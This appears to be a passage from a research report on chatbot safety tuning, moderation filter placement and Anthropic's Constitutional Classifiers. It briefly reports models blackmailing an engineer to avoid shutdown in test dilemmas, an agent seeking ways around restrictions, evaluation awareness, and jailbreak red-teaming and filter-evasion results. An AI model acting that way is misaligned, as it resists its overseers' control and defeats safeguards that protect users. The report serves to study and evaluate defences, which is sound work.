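The second stage is reinforcement learning, the same reward-driven training used in preference feedback, but with two reward models. One gives each reply a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. The other gives it a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*.

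Some invented scores for replies to one dual-use request show what the multiplication does.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Because the developers multiply the two scores, dangerous instructions score zero however helpful they are, and a bare refusal scores low. If the developers added the scores instead, the full instructions would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely distinguish between them.

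The last row shows a weakness in the design. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for maximum helpfulness within strict limits, but under their formula a reply that slightly breaks the policy can score higher than one that respects it. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline replies.

### GPT-5 against o3, and a controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues compared training on refusals with training on safe completions, first in a controlled experiment and then in production models. The experiment used a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and trained one version on refusals and the other on safe completions. Both versions had the same architecture, pretraining text and amount of safety training. The production models were o3, which OpenAI had trained on refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained on safe completions.

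The test prompts were about 9,000 anonymised messages from ChatGPT users, chosen because they raised safety questions. More than half concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest covered erotic content, hate speech and private data. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then graded each reply as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy for the prompt's category, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. It also labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious from the wording alone, and tended to pick the harsher label.

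Human reviewers also compared the models' replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply.

| Measure | Controlled pair: refusals to safe completions | Production pair: o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, dual-use prompts (automated) | Improved | Up 9 percentage points |
| Safe replies, malicious prompts (automated) | About the same | Up 10 percentage points |
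| Helpfulness of safe replies, malicious prompts | Up more than 1 point out of 4 | Higher |
| Replies that human reviewers judged safe | 87% to 90% | 85% to 90% |
| Pairs in which reviewers found the newer method's reply more helpful (older method's in brackets) | 53% (30%) | 56% (32%) |

The dual-use gain is better supported than the 10-point gain on malicious prompts, because it appears in both comparisons. The malicious-prompt gain appears only between o3 and GPT-5, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion more effectively. That could explain the difference, but so could any of GPT-5's other changes. They did not test a version of GPT-5 trained on refusals, which would be necessary to separate these explanations.

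In the controlled comparison, safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity. This would be expected if training had exploited the small trade-off in the reward formula, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks because of how the grader's scale treats refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply that offers some safety education scores 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives scores 3. A model that adds education or alternatives to its refusals therefore gains a point or two without giving the user any more of what they asked for. These additions still matter to someone whose innocent question the model has misread. For benign and dual-use prompts, the helpfulness gains in the controlled comparison were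 small.

The newer method also made unsafe replies less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, a grader rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe replies, so the share of all its replies that were moderately or highly harmful must have been more than 65 percent lower than o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safe-completion training didn't make replies safe more often, but its unsafe replies were again less severe, and its safe ones scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

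OpenAI used the same policies to train the models and to grade them. A model that has learned to satisfy one automated grader will probably score well with a similar one, whether or not its replies are safer. The best evidence that safety did improve comes from the human reviewers, who never saw the policies and still rated the newer method as slightly safer. The share of replies they called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5. But OpenAI recruited these reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, so they may miss the one detail that makes a technical answer dangerous.

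These figures also don't estimate rates for ordinary users, because the researchers chose sensitive prompts and measured the models' replies rather than what a complete service would have displayed.

### GPT-6 Astra and attack prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent figures from the company's own safety tests. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most quoted result, published shortly before the release in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber tests, while Sol refused 59 percent.

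Those requests were attack prompts written to get past a model's safety training, not ordinary requests for help with hacking. OpenAI used other AI models to generate them and switched off its external filters, so the test measured the model alone. OpenAI also ran the same kind of test for biology and violence.

| Attack prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
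| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Part of this large apparent improvement comes from the way OpenAI built the test. OpenAI explains that the prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so Sol's low scores are expected. Suppose two models each fail on 5 percent of all attack prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A test made only of prompts that beat the first model would give it a score of 0 and the second a score of about 95 percent, although they are equally safe.

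Training on similar prompts could inflate Astra's scores as well. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. The published scores combine the two halves. But even if all of Astra's cyber failures were in the unfamiliar half, it would still have refused 83 percent of the prompts in that half, so it did not just learn to refuse one attacker's prompts.

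Another test avoids the selection problem, because its attackers read the model's answers during a conversation and change their approach to suit whichever model they face. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is a demanding standard, because a model that fails on 1 percent of attempts has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. This is stronger evidence of real improvement than the jump from 59 to 91.5 percent.

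### GPT-6 Astra on other requests

On requests not designed as attacks, the changes are much smaller and sometimes go in the opposite direction. In a test of cybersecurity chats drawn from real use, Astra's safety score was 97.0 percent, slightly below Sol's 98.3 percent, a difference that testing only attack prompts would have missed.

In biology, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of severe requests, up from 94.3 percent for Sol, and to 97.0 percent of dual-use requests, up from 91.1 percent. But it wrongly refused 2.2 percent of benign questions, twice Sol's 1.1 percent. Both rates were well below the 8.3 percent for GPT-5.5, an older model.

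For requests in general, however, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer needless warnings than its predecessors, while handling harmful requests more safely. Both findings can be true, since false refusals may fall overall while rising in a field where the developer has made the model more cautious. A biology teacher, for example, could then get more false refusals from Astra than from earlier models.

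OpenAI tests for harmful content more broadly using difficult conversations from real traffic, particularly ones that earlier models handled badly. Astra matched or outperformed Sol in every category. It also improved in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot, where a simulated user keeps pushing for a bad response. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these hard cases do not represent normal use.

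Astra also scored higher than Sol in all six categories of a test for users under 18. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had built new rules for teenagers into the model's training, but it ran this test with its under-18 protections in place, so some of the gain may come from safeguards outside the model.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models from the same family, help to separate these effects. Both resisted attack prompts far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-6 Sol, for example, refused 85.8 percent of the high-risk biology prompts. Yet on the difficult everyday conversations and the mental health simulations, both performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Training a model to resist attacks evidently does little by itself to improve its responses to distressed users who are not attacking it. OpenAI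 also warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

The Astra results are good evidence that OpenAI's newer model is safer on these tests, but comparing successive models can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from safety training. OpenAI also changed Astra's pretraining data, reinforcement learning methods and general ability, and a more able model may simply understand the rules better.

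### How far training carries over

No developer can write a training example for every harmful request, so the value of safety fine-tuning depends on how well it generalises. A model that has not generalised can still pass a test that resembles its training examples.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. They started from a test in which AI models face fictional ethical dilemmas. In earlier trials, models from several companies had sometimes taken badly harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but the models did no better on separate audits, so the score was no longer a good guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

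Training worked better when it was less similar to the test. After researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting in a dilemma. Documents explaining Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. These results suggest that teaching a model the reasons behind a rule can carry over to new situations better than drilling it on correct responses. But the test measures what a model does on its own initiative, so it is only indirect evidence of how a chatbot handles harmful requests from users.

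The same fine-tuning examples can also have different effects on different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. If this holds for safety tuning in general, a developer can't assume that examples that worked on one model will have the same effect on the next.

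Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is fairly pessimistic about alignment training. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement rather than a measured rate. It doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training can carry over a long way.

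Some evidence from OpenAI supports the optimistic view. OpenAI built several tests after Astra's training finished, so they could not have influenced the training. In one, the model gets a warning or is denied access while working on a task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. Like Anthropic's dilemmas, this tests an agent's own conduct.

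Models' awareness of being tested may also confound these comparisons. In 8.8 percent of simulated coding tasks at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of awareness that it was being evaluated, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, even if the test is new. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its results.

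### Failures that tuning leaves to other measures

Some of the remaining failures result from repeated attempts. A tuned model still occasionally complies with harmful requests, so an attacker can keep trying until it does, unless a filter blocks the answer or the operator suspends the account.

Other failures are spread over several messages. Safe-completion training scores one reply to one prompt, so it is poorly suited to preventing harm that someone assembles from individually acceptable answers, perhaps in separate chats. Signs of suicidal or violent intent may also emerge only over a long conversation. OpenAI partly addresses this with a system outside the model that collects safety signals across conversations. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, but this depends on monitoring to identify those accounts.

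Training can also go wrong because the policy is incomplete. The reward measures compliance with written rules, so it doesn't penalize the model for harms the rules don't cover. Developers have to learn about the gap from users or testers before they can train against it, as OpenAI did with its October 2025 update on distressed users.

A new version of a model can lose a safe behaviour that the old one had. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when OpenAI's biological classifiers were switched off. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not shown this weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused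 every request in the test.

Every variant with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the other safeguards would have protected users from this fault. They would also have hidden it from anyone who tested only the finished service. SecureBio found the fault because OpenAI let its testers switch off one layer of safeguards.

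## Adding a moderation filter to a safety-tuned model: experiments on placement

Switching off a moderation filter can also show how much it adds to a model that already has safety training. Hu and colleagues, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, recorded two tuned models' replies with the filters off, then worked out what users would have seen if a filter had checked the users' messages, the models' replies or both. Because every arrangement uses the same recorded conversations, the differences come from the filter's position and not from chance variation in the replies.

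### The conversations and the filter

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 short English prompts involving sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm, at four levels of severity from Safe to High. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the other 961. Annotators then labelled each prompt and each reply separately on the same four levels. Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the conversations, and two more reviewers helped settle their disagreements. One of the original annotators labelled the rest alone.

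The filter was Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service. It scores text from 0 to 7 in each of the four categories, where 0 and 1 mean Safe, 2 and 3 Low, 4 and 5 Medium, and 6 and 7 High, according to *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a companion paper on the same conversations. In the main comparison, the filter blocked any text it scored as Medium or above. Hu and colleagues counted a text as harmful if the annotators rated it Medium or above in any category, so a filter that always agreed with the annotators would have blocked every harmful text and nothing else.

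### What the tuned models did alone

With no filter, 37 of the 618 harmful prompts (6 percent) and 9 of the 632 harmless prompts drew a harmful reply. No untuned model answered the same prompts, so the study can't show how much safety tuning contributed to these low rates. A filter could improve at most 46 of the 1,250 conversations, but it could make any of the other 1,204 worse.

Hu, Wei and Atluri compared the severity of each reply with that of its prompt. The reply was milder in 61 percent of conversations, equally severe in 36 percent and more severe in 3 percent, or 40 conversations. In 32 of those 40, the prompt was Safe in every category, so even a perfect input filter would have let it through. One such prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe, and GPT-4 described how it crushed fingers and broke bones.

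The models did worst on sexual content. When a prompt was rated at least Low in that category, 24.9 percent of the replies were also rated at least Low, compared with 7 to 11 percent in the other categories. But these labels measure how explicit a text is, which is not quite the same as how dangerous it is. Annotators rated only seven replies High, and one of them was advice to an adult on using restraints safely.

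### Filtering messages, replies or both

| Arrangement | Harmful exposure | Usefulness | Harmful replies shown | Turns blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.68% | 94.00% | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply filter | 2.40% | 85.68% | 30 | 120 | 26 |
| Input filter | 1.28% | 47.84% | 16 | 622 | 41 |
| Both | 0.96% | 45.84% | 12 | 651 | 65 |

The reply filter did surprisingly badly, scoring 30 of the 46 harmful replies below Medium even though it checked the same text that annotators had called harmful. The length of the replies is probably part of the reason. Hu and colleagues note that the filter is better suited to short text that resembles a prompt, and the median reply was 152 words, compared with 17 for the median prompt. A few graphic sentences are harder to detect inside a long, mostly informative answer.

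General-purpose language models had the same difficulty when Hu, Wei and Atluri used them as graders. GPT-5 found 92 percent of the harmful labels on prompts but only 48 percent of those on replies, and fewer than a quarter of its harmful verdicts on replies were correct. Many errors involved educational explanations, or alarming words in a harmless context. This suggests that replies are harder to classify than prompts, although these graders are not the Azure filter and the test counted Low as harmful.

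The Azure filter also did not reliably recognise the most severe replies. When Hu and colleagues set it to block only text that it scored as High, it stopped none of the seven replies that annotators had rated High.

The input filter had the opposite problem. It classified prompts well, flagging 581 of the 618 harmful ones, but the models already answered nearly all of those safely. Of its 622 blocks, 30 prevented a harmful reply and 592 withheld a harmless one. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes the same weakness in input filters for models that read images as well as text.

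The fall in usefulness to 47.84 percent needs careful reading because about half the prompts in this benchmark were harmful. The reply filter let through 498 useful replies that the input filter would have prevented. No more than 41 of those can have been replies to harmless prompts, so over 90 percent were replies to harmful ones. Many operators won't much mind if someone who sends a harmful prompt gets a stock message instead of a considerate refusal. On harmless prompts alone, the two filters are much closer, with the input filter blocking 6.5 percent and the reply filter 4.1 percent.

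Self-harm is the exception. If someone describes wanting to hurt themselves, their message may well count as harmful on this scale. An input filter would then send them a template instead of the tuned model's careful answer, which could matter a great deal to them.

The counts also allow a rough check on whether tuning and filtering tend to fail on the same prompts. The input filter missed 37 of the 618 harmful prompts, or 6 percent, and the models happened to fail on the same number. If these failures were unrelated, the filter would have missed about 2 of the prompts on which the models failed. It missed at least 7, because 16 harmful replies got past it and at most 9 of them answered harmless prompts. So the filter was at least three times as likely to miss a harmful prompt if the model had also failed on it. The sample is small, but this is direct evidence that tuning and filtering share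 some weaknesses.

The input and reply filters had less overlap in their misses. Of the 46 harmful replies, 12 got past both filters, compared with about 10 expected if the misses had been independent. Applying one classifier to both the input and the reply seems to have worked almost as well as using two independent filters, although with 46 cases the true overlap could be considerably larger.

### How an exposure ceiling decides the choice

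No arrangement is best on both measures, so Hu and colleagues suggest that an operator decide how much harmful exposure it will tolerate, then pick the most useful arrangement within that limit. On this benchmark, that is the reply filter if the limit is 2.40 percent or higher, the input filter if it is between 1.28 and 2.40 percent, and both filters together if it is between 0.96 and 1.28 percent. None of the three arrangements meets a limit below 0.96 percent.

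Adding the input filter to the reply filter lost about four times as many useful turns per harmful reply stopped as adding the reply filter alone. Compared with no filter, the reply filter stopped 16 harmful replies and lost 104 useful turns, or between 6 and 7 useful turns per harmful reply. Adding the input filter stopped 18 more harmful replies and lost another 498 useful turns, or about 28 per harmful reply.

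These ceilings apply only to this mixture of prompts, in which harm is far more common than in ordinary use. They are also imprecise. The reply filter's 2.40 percent comes from only 30 harmful replies, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.69 to 3.41 percent, so an operator couldn't be sure of meeting a ceiling of 2.5 percent.

The best placement also depends on the threshold. When Hu and colleagues lowered both the filter's threshold and the definition of harm to Low, the input filter and the reply filter each let through about 46 of 141 harmful replies. The reply filter kept 53 percent of turns useful, compared with 30 percent for the input filter, so there was no reason to use the input filter alone at that setting.

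### Rewriting flagged replies

Hu and colleagues tested eleven ways of rewriting flagged replies, and chose one that works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes its reply and the filter scores it. If the score is below the threshold, the user sees the reply unchanged.
2. If the filter flags the reply, probes classify the user's request by subject, and decide whether the service should refuse it or attempt a safe answer.
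3. That decision selects a set of instructions for a small open model, Qwen3-4B. It writes either a revised answer or a refusal that refers to the request and suggests an alternative.
4. The same filter scores the new text. If the text passes, the user sees it. Otherwise the service blocks the turn, with no second attempt.

The filter flagged 120 replies, and 117 of the replacements passed. Human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant, and usefulness rose from 85.68 to 95.04 percent, slightly higher than with no filter, because rewriting turned some harmful replies into useful ones. Finding no harmful text among the 117 replacements is encouraging, but the true rate of harmful replacements could still be up to about 2.5 percent.

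The same 30 harmful replies still reached the user, because the filter never flagged them and so they were never sent to the rewriter. Rewriting makes a filter's false alarms less damaging but doesn't help with harmful replies that the filter misses.

The gain in usefulness also overstates the method's benefit. Only 16 of the 120 flagged replies were harmful, yet the probes sent 83 to be replaced with refusals, so at least 67 of those 83 were harmless. In one case, a user claimed that Hindus were less intelligent than the user's own group. GPT-5.1 or GPT-4 had explained why the claim was false and what does account for differences in success. The replacement cited a policy against harmful stereotypes and suggested a discussion of evidence. Both versions count as useful, but the original was clearly better.

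Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 replacements by hand. The revised answers averaged 248 words, down from 382, and the refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326. In some conversations related to self-harm, the replacement left out a helpline or other crisis information that the original reply had included. The reviewers didn't record how many conversations were at risk of this, so the rate is unknown. The omission is serious, but the measures of usefulness and harmful exposure don't capture it, because a reply can be safe and relevant without a helpline number. An operator that rewrites replies would need a separate rule to preserve such information.

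Speed depended mostly on how the service classified the request. Classification and rewriting took 0.47 seconds on average with probes, compared with 13.8 seconds when language models did the classification. The rewriter was the same, and the results were about as good. These times exclude the original reply and both filter checks, so users would wait longer.

### Prompts from real users

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using a version of the rewriting system built from public components. GPT-5 wrote new replies, a small public classifier acted as the filter, and language models did the grading.

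| Arrangement | Harmful exposure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.33% | 95.79% |
| Reply filter | 0.62% | 92.55% |
| Input filter | 0.28% | 84.31% |
| Both | 0.19% | 83.20% |
| Reply filter with rewriting | 0.62% | 95.99% |

The order is the same as before, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the Azure filter or on one set of prompts. But the gap in usefulness between the reply filter and the input filter shrank from 38 points to 8, as one would expect, because human labellers had marked only 13 percent of these prompts as toxic.

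About half of the prompts came from the filter's training data. As an input filter, it let through 4 of 38 harmful replies on those prompts and 12 of 37 on the new ones, a miss rate about three times as high. The arrangements ranked in the same order on the new prompts alone.

The rewriter's instructions might produce text that passes the filter without being any safer. An automatic search had refined them to produce text that scored well, with 60 percent of the score based on passing the filter, 30 percent on relevance and only 10 percent on a separate check for harm. The graders found no harmful replacements, but the harm grader's creators had validated it on prompts, not replies.

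Neither set of prompts resembles typical traffic, so Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 inputs that a production service had received over two days. They compared using both filters with using the reply filter alone. Dropping the input filter reduced blocks on harmless prompts from about 178 to 140 (from 0.118 to 0.093 percent of turns). The number of harmful replies shown rose from about 118 to 120 (from 0.0785 to 0.0798 percent of replies shown).

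So for an ordinary user of that service, the filter's position hardly mattered. The difference of two harmful replies is also too small to trust, because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations and an automatic grader labeled them instead. The replay has no figures for the service without a filter, so it can't show how much harm either arrangement prevented.

All three comparisons examine one message and one reply at a time, so they would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. The benchmark is entirely in English. None of the comparisons includes an audit. Hu and colleagues kept the filters fixed, whereas a company that found the 30 missed replies in an audit could retrain the filter on them and measure the result.

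### The same comparison with a different filter

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had already tried all three arrangements, using Llama Guard 3 as the filter, on its largest tuned model at the time, with 405 billion parameters. The English results are given as changes relative to the model's rates without the filter, so a 95 percent increase in false refusals means they nearly doubled.

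| Text that Llama Guard 3 checks | Harmful replies | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | −76% | +95% |
| Replies | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

With Llama Guard 3, filtering replies stopped as much harm as filtering prompts and added far fewer false refusals. Meta had trained the model on both prompts and replies, and had generated extra harmful replies for that training. This supports the idea that the Azure filter did badly on replies because it was poorly suited to them. A better reply filter would have weakened the case for blocking prompts.

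Filtering at both positions left 14 percent of the original harmful replies. If misses at the two positions had been independent, only about 6 percent (24 percent of 25 percent) would have remained.

The effect of filter placement differed widely between kinds of harm. For hate, checking replies cut harmful answers by 82 percent, while checking prompts cut them by only 36 percent. For suicide and self-harm, checking prompts worked better, with a cut of 62 percent compared with 31 percent for checking replies. These figures probably come from few harmful replies per category, but a service for people in distress would still be unwise to choose a position based on the overall average. Results also varied by language, with checks on both prompts and replies cutting harmful replies by 86 percent in English, 59 percent in French and 48 percent in Italian.

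Llama Guard was weaker against requests for help with cybercrime. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), checking both prompts and replies reduced harmful answers by 50.4 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model and 53.9 percent for a smaller version. The false refusal rate on borderline but legitimate requests was 2 percent when the filter checked only replies and 10 percent when it checked both.

### A filter on a weakly guarded model

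A filter should help more when the model behind it refuses less. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2 percent) on its own. The filter was Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability. When it screened only prompts, it cut the number of harmful prompts answered to 17 (2.4 percent). Among 250 harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones, the number left unanswered rose from 3 to 27 (10.8 percent).

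Jev blocked 698 harmful prompts, about 510 of which the small model would otherwise have answered. A person checked a sample of 40 of the small model's answers and found that 34 were harmful. The Azure filter, placed in front of GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, blocked 581 harmful prompts, at most 30 of which would have drawn a harmful reply. A filter can thus be close to essential for one model and mostly redundant for another, even though it classifies prompts about equally well.

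Different prompts and filters could explain some of this contrast. None of these experiments tests the same model before and after safety tuning, with and without the same filter, so the evidence that tuning and filtering work better together still comes from comparing separate studies.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a compromise between checking prompts and checking replies. Prompts that scored below 0.3 went straight to the model, and Jev blocked those that scored 0.9 or more. For the prompts in between, the model wrote a reply and Jev checked that instead. For example, the question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, enough for the simple filter to block it, but the model's answer scored 0.03 and passed. However, 6 of the 13 replies that the second check blocked were harmless.

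The compromise cut unanswered harmless prompts to 4.0 percent, while 5.6 percent of harmful prompts got an answer. Raising the simpler filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 gave the same 4.0 percent, but only 4.6 percent of harmful prompts got an answer. With its own thresholds tuned, the compromise reached 3.9 percent, but that small advantage disappeared on prompts not used for tuning. An operator with limited time would probably do better to set one threshold carefully than to add a second check.

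### Training a model for the filter it will face

Developers usually tune a model and build its filter separately. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, kept the filter in place and changed the tuning to suit it. They argue that training a model only to avoid the filter pushes its replies to just below the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes.

Their argument can be put in terms of a reply's harm score *t* and the filter's threshold τ. As *t* rises, showing the reply becomes less valuable and blocking it becomes more valuable. If the operator has set τ at the point where the two are equal, the service gets the least value from a reply that scores exactly τ. The model should therefore produce replies that are far from the threshold in either direction. With τ at 0.5, Ball and Haupt trained it on the reward

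helpfulness + |*t* − 0.5|.

Under the second term, a harmful reply that scores 0.98 gets the same reward as a safe one that scores 0.02. The method allows this because the filter should catch the harmful reply, so the method depends on the filter rarely being both confident and wrong.

Ball and Haupt trained four open models with between half a billion and 14 billion parameters. They put each trained model and its original version behind the same filter, an earlier release of Llama Guard, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the resulting outputs. On a scale where 0 means harmless, average harm scores fell in all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Helpfulness rose slightly in two models and didn't change measurably in the others.

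Some of this gain may come from the extra training. When Ball and Haupt trained models on the helpfulness reward alone, neither that reward nor the combined one was consistently better. Training on only the distance from the threshold worked at least as well as helpfulness alone, which is better evidence for their idea, but it taught the smallest model to refuse almost everything.

They also tried rewarding the model for more blatant replies to harmful prompts, reasoning that the filter would catch them more easily. Harm scores rose in three of the four models, because the models refused less often and the filter missed some harmful replies.

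Filter quality mattered even when the reward was sound. With ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller classifier, training on distance from the threshold cut the 7-billion-parameter model's harm score from 0.46 to 0.11 but also lowered its helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. Ball and Haupt haven't tested what happens when a model trained for one filter runs behind another. Operators would need to know this before adopting the method, since they often change a filter without retraining the model.

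## Classifiers against the most dangerous requests: red-team trials

The filters in those experiments covered broad subjects such as hate and self-harm. For a few subjects where a single failure could be catastrophic, some developers build separate classifiers and pay people to attack them. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

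Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, attack methods that work on almost every question in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers at many steps, so a method that works on only one question is of limited use. As an illustration, they assumed that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers in a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because an attack that works at one step is more likely to work at the next, and the attacker may find a missing answer elsewhere.

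### From written rules to classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues used these lists to make a classifier as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless replies.
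2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples, and a model adds imitation attacks, so that the same content appears in many forms.
4. The developers fine-tune one language model to score prompts and another to score replies, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

The allowed list is essential for limiting false refusals because it supplies harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. If a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting and labelling real messages.

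The output classifier updates its score with each token and stops the reply if the score crosses the threshold. The service can therefore display text as the model writes it.

### The 2025 trials

Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems, and it's easy to credit one with the other's results.

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automated grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in the answers of a model without safeguards. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417), none of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter standard that required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got answers to more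 than six questions, even across all their reports combined. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

The other system was a more practical version for chemical weapons alone. Against a set of synthetic attacks, it cut attack success from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it required 23.7 percent more computation. However, the synthetic attacks were a fixed set, and red-teamers had not yet attacked this version. The thousands of hours of human testing are therefore evidence only for the first system, which was too strict to use.

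The human trial also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One report appeared to succeed on all ten questions because of this error. Anthropic's later summary says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, although the paper reports none. Anthropic may be counting this report or a result from a separate contest.

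### Judging the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness the researchers had found in the first generation of classifiers. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply, but neither checked the two together. A reply such as "Double the quantity and leave it overnight" is harmless if the question was about bread but may be dangerous if it was about chemicals.

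They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt, then scores the reply in small batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. This made the system harder to get past in red-teaming but about 50 percent more expensive to run, because a larger model now had to check every reply.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large classifier instead of refusing them. Its threshold for flagging an exchange can be low because a false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone.

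Suppose the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of a unit. If the small classifier escalates 10 percent of exchanges to the large one, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the small classifier accounts for 77 percent of it. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a threefold reduction came from updating the large classifier and its software, and the cascade design itself contributed less than a factor of two.

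### The probe

Since most of the remaining cost came from checking everything with the small classifier, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which reuses activations that the chatbot model has already computed. Let a(t) be the list of activations at token t, taken from all the model's layers. The probe calculates

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

and converts the result into a probability of harm, 1 / (1 + e^−z(t)). Training sets the weights w and the constant b. This takes very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

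A raw score for each token would be too jumpy. One flag ends the whole reply, so a single misleading token could block a harmless answer. During training, the probe therefore averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens:

s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

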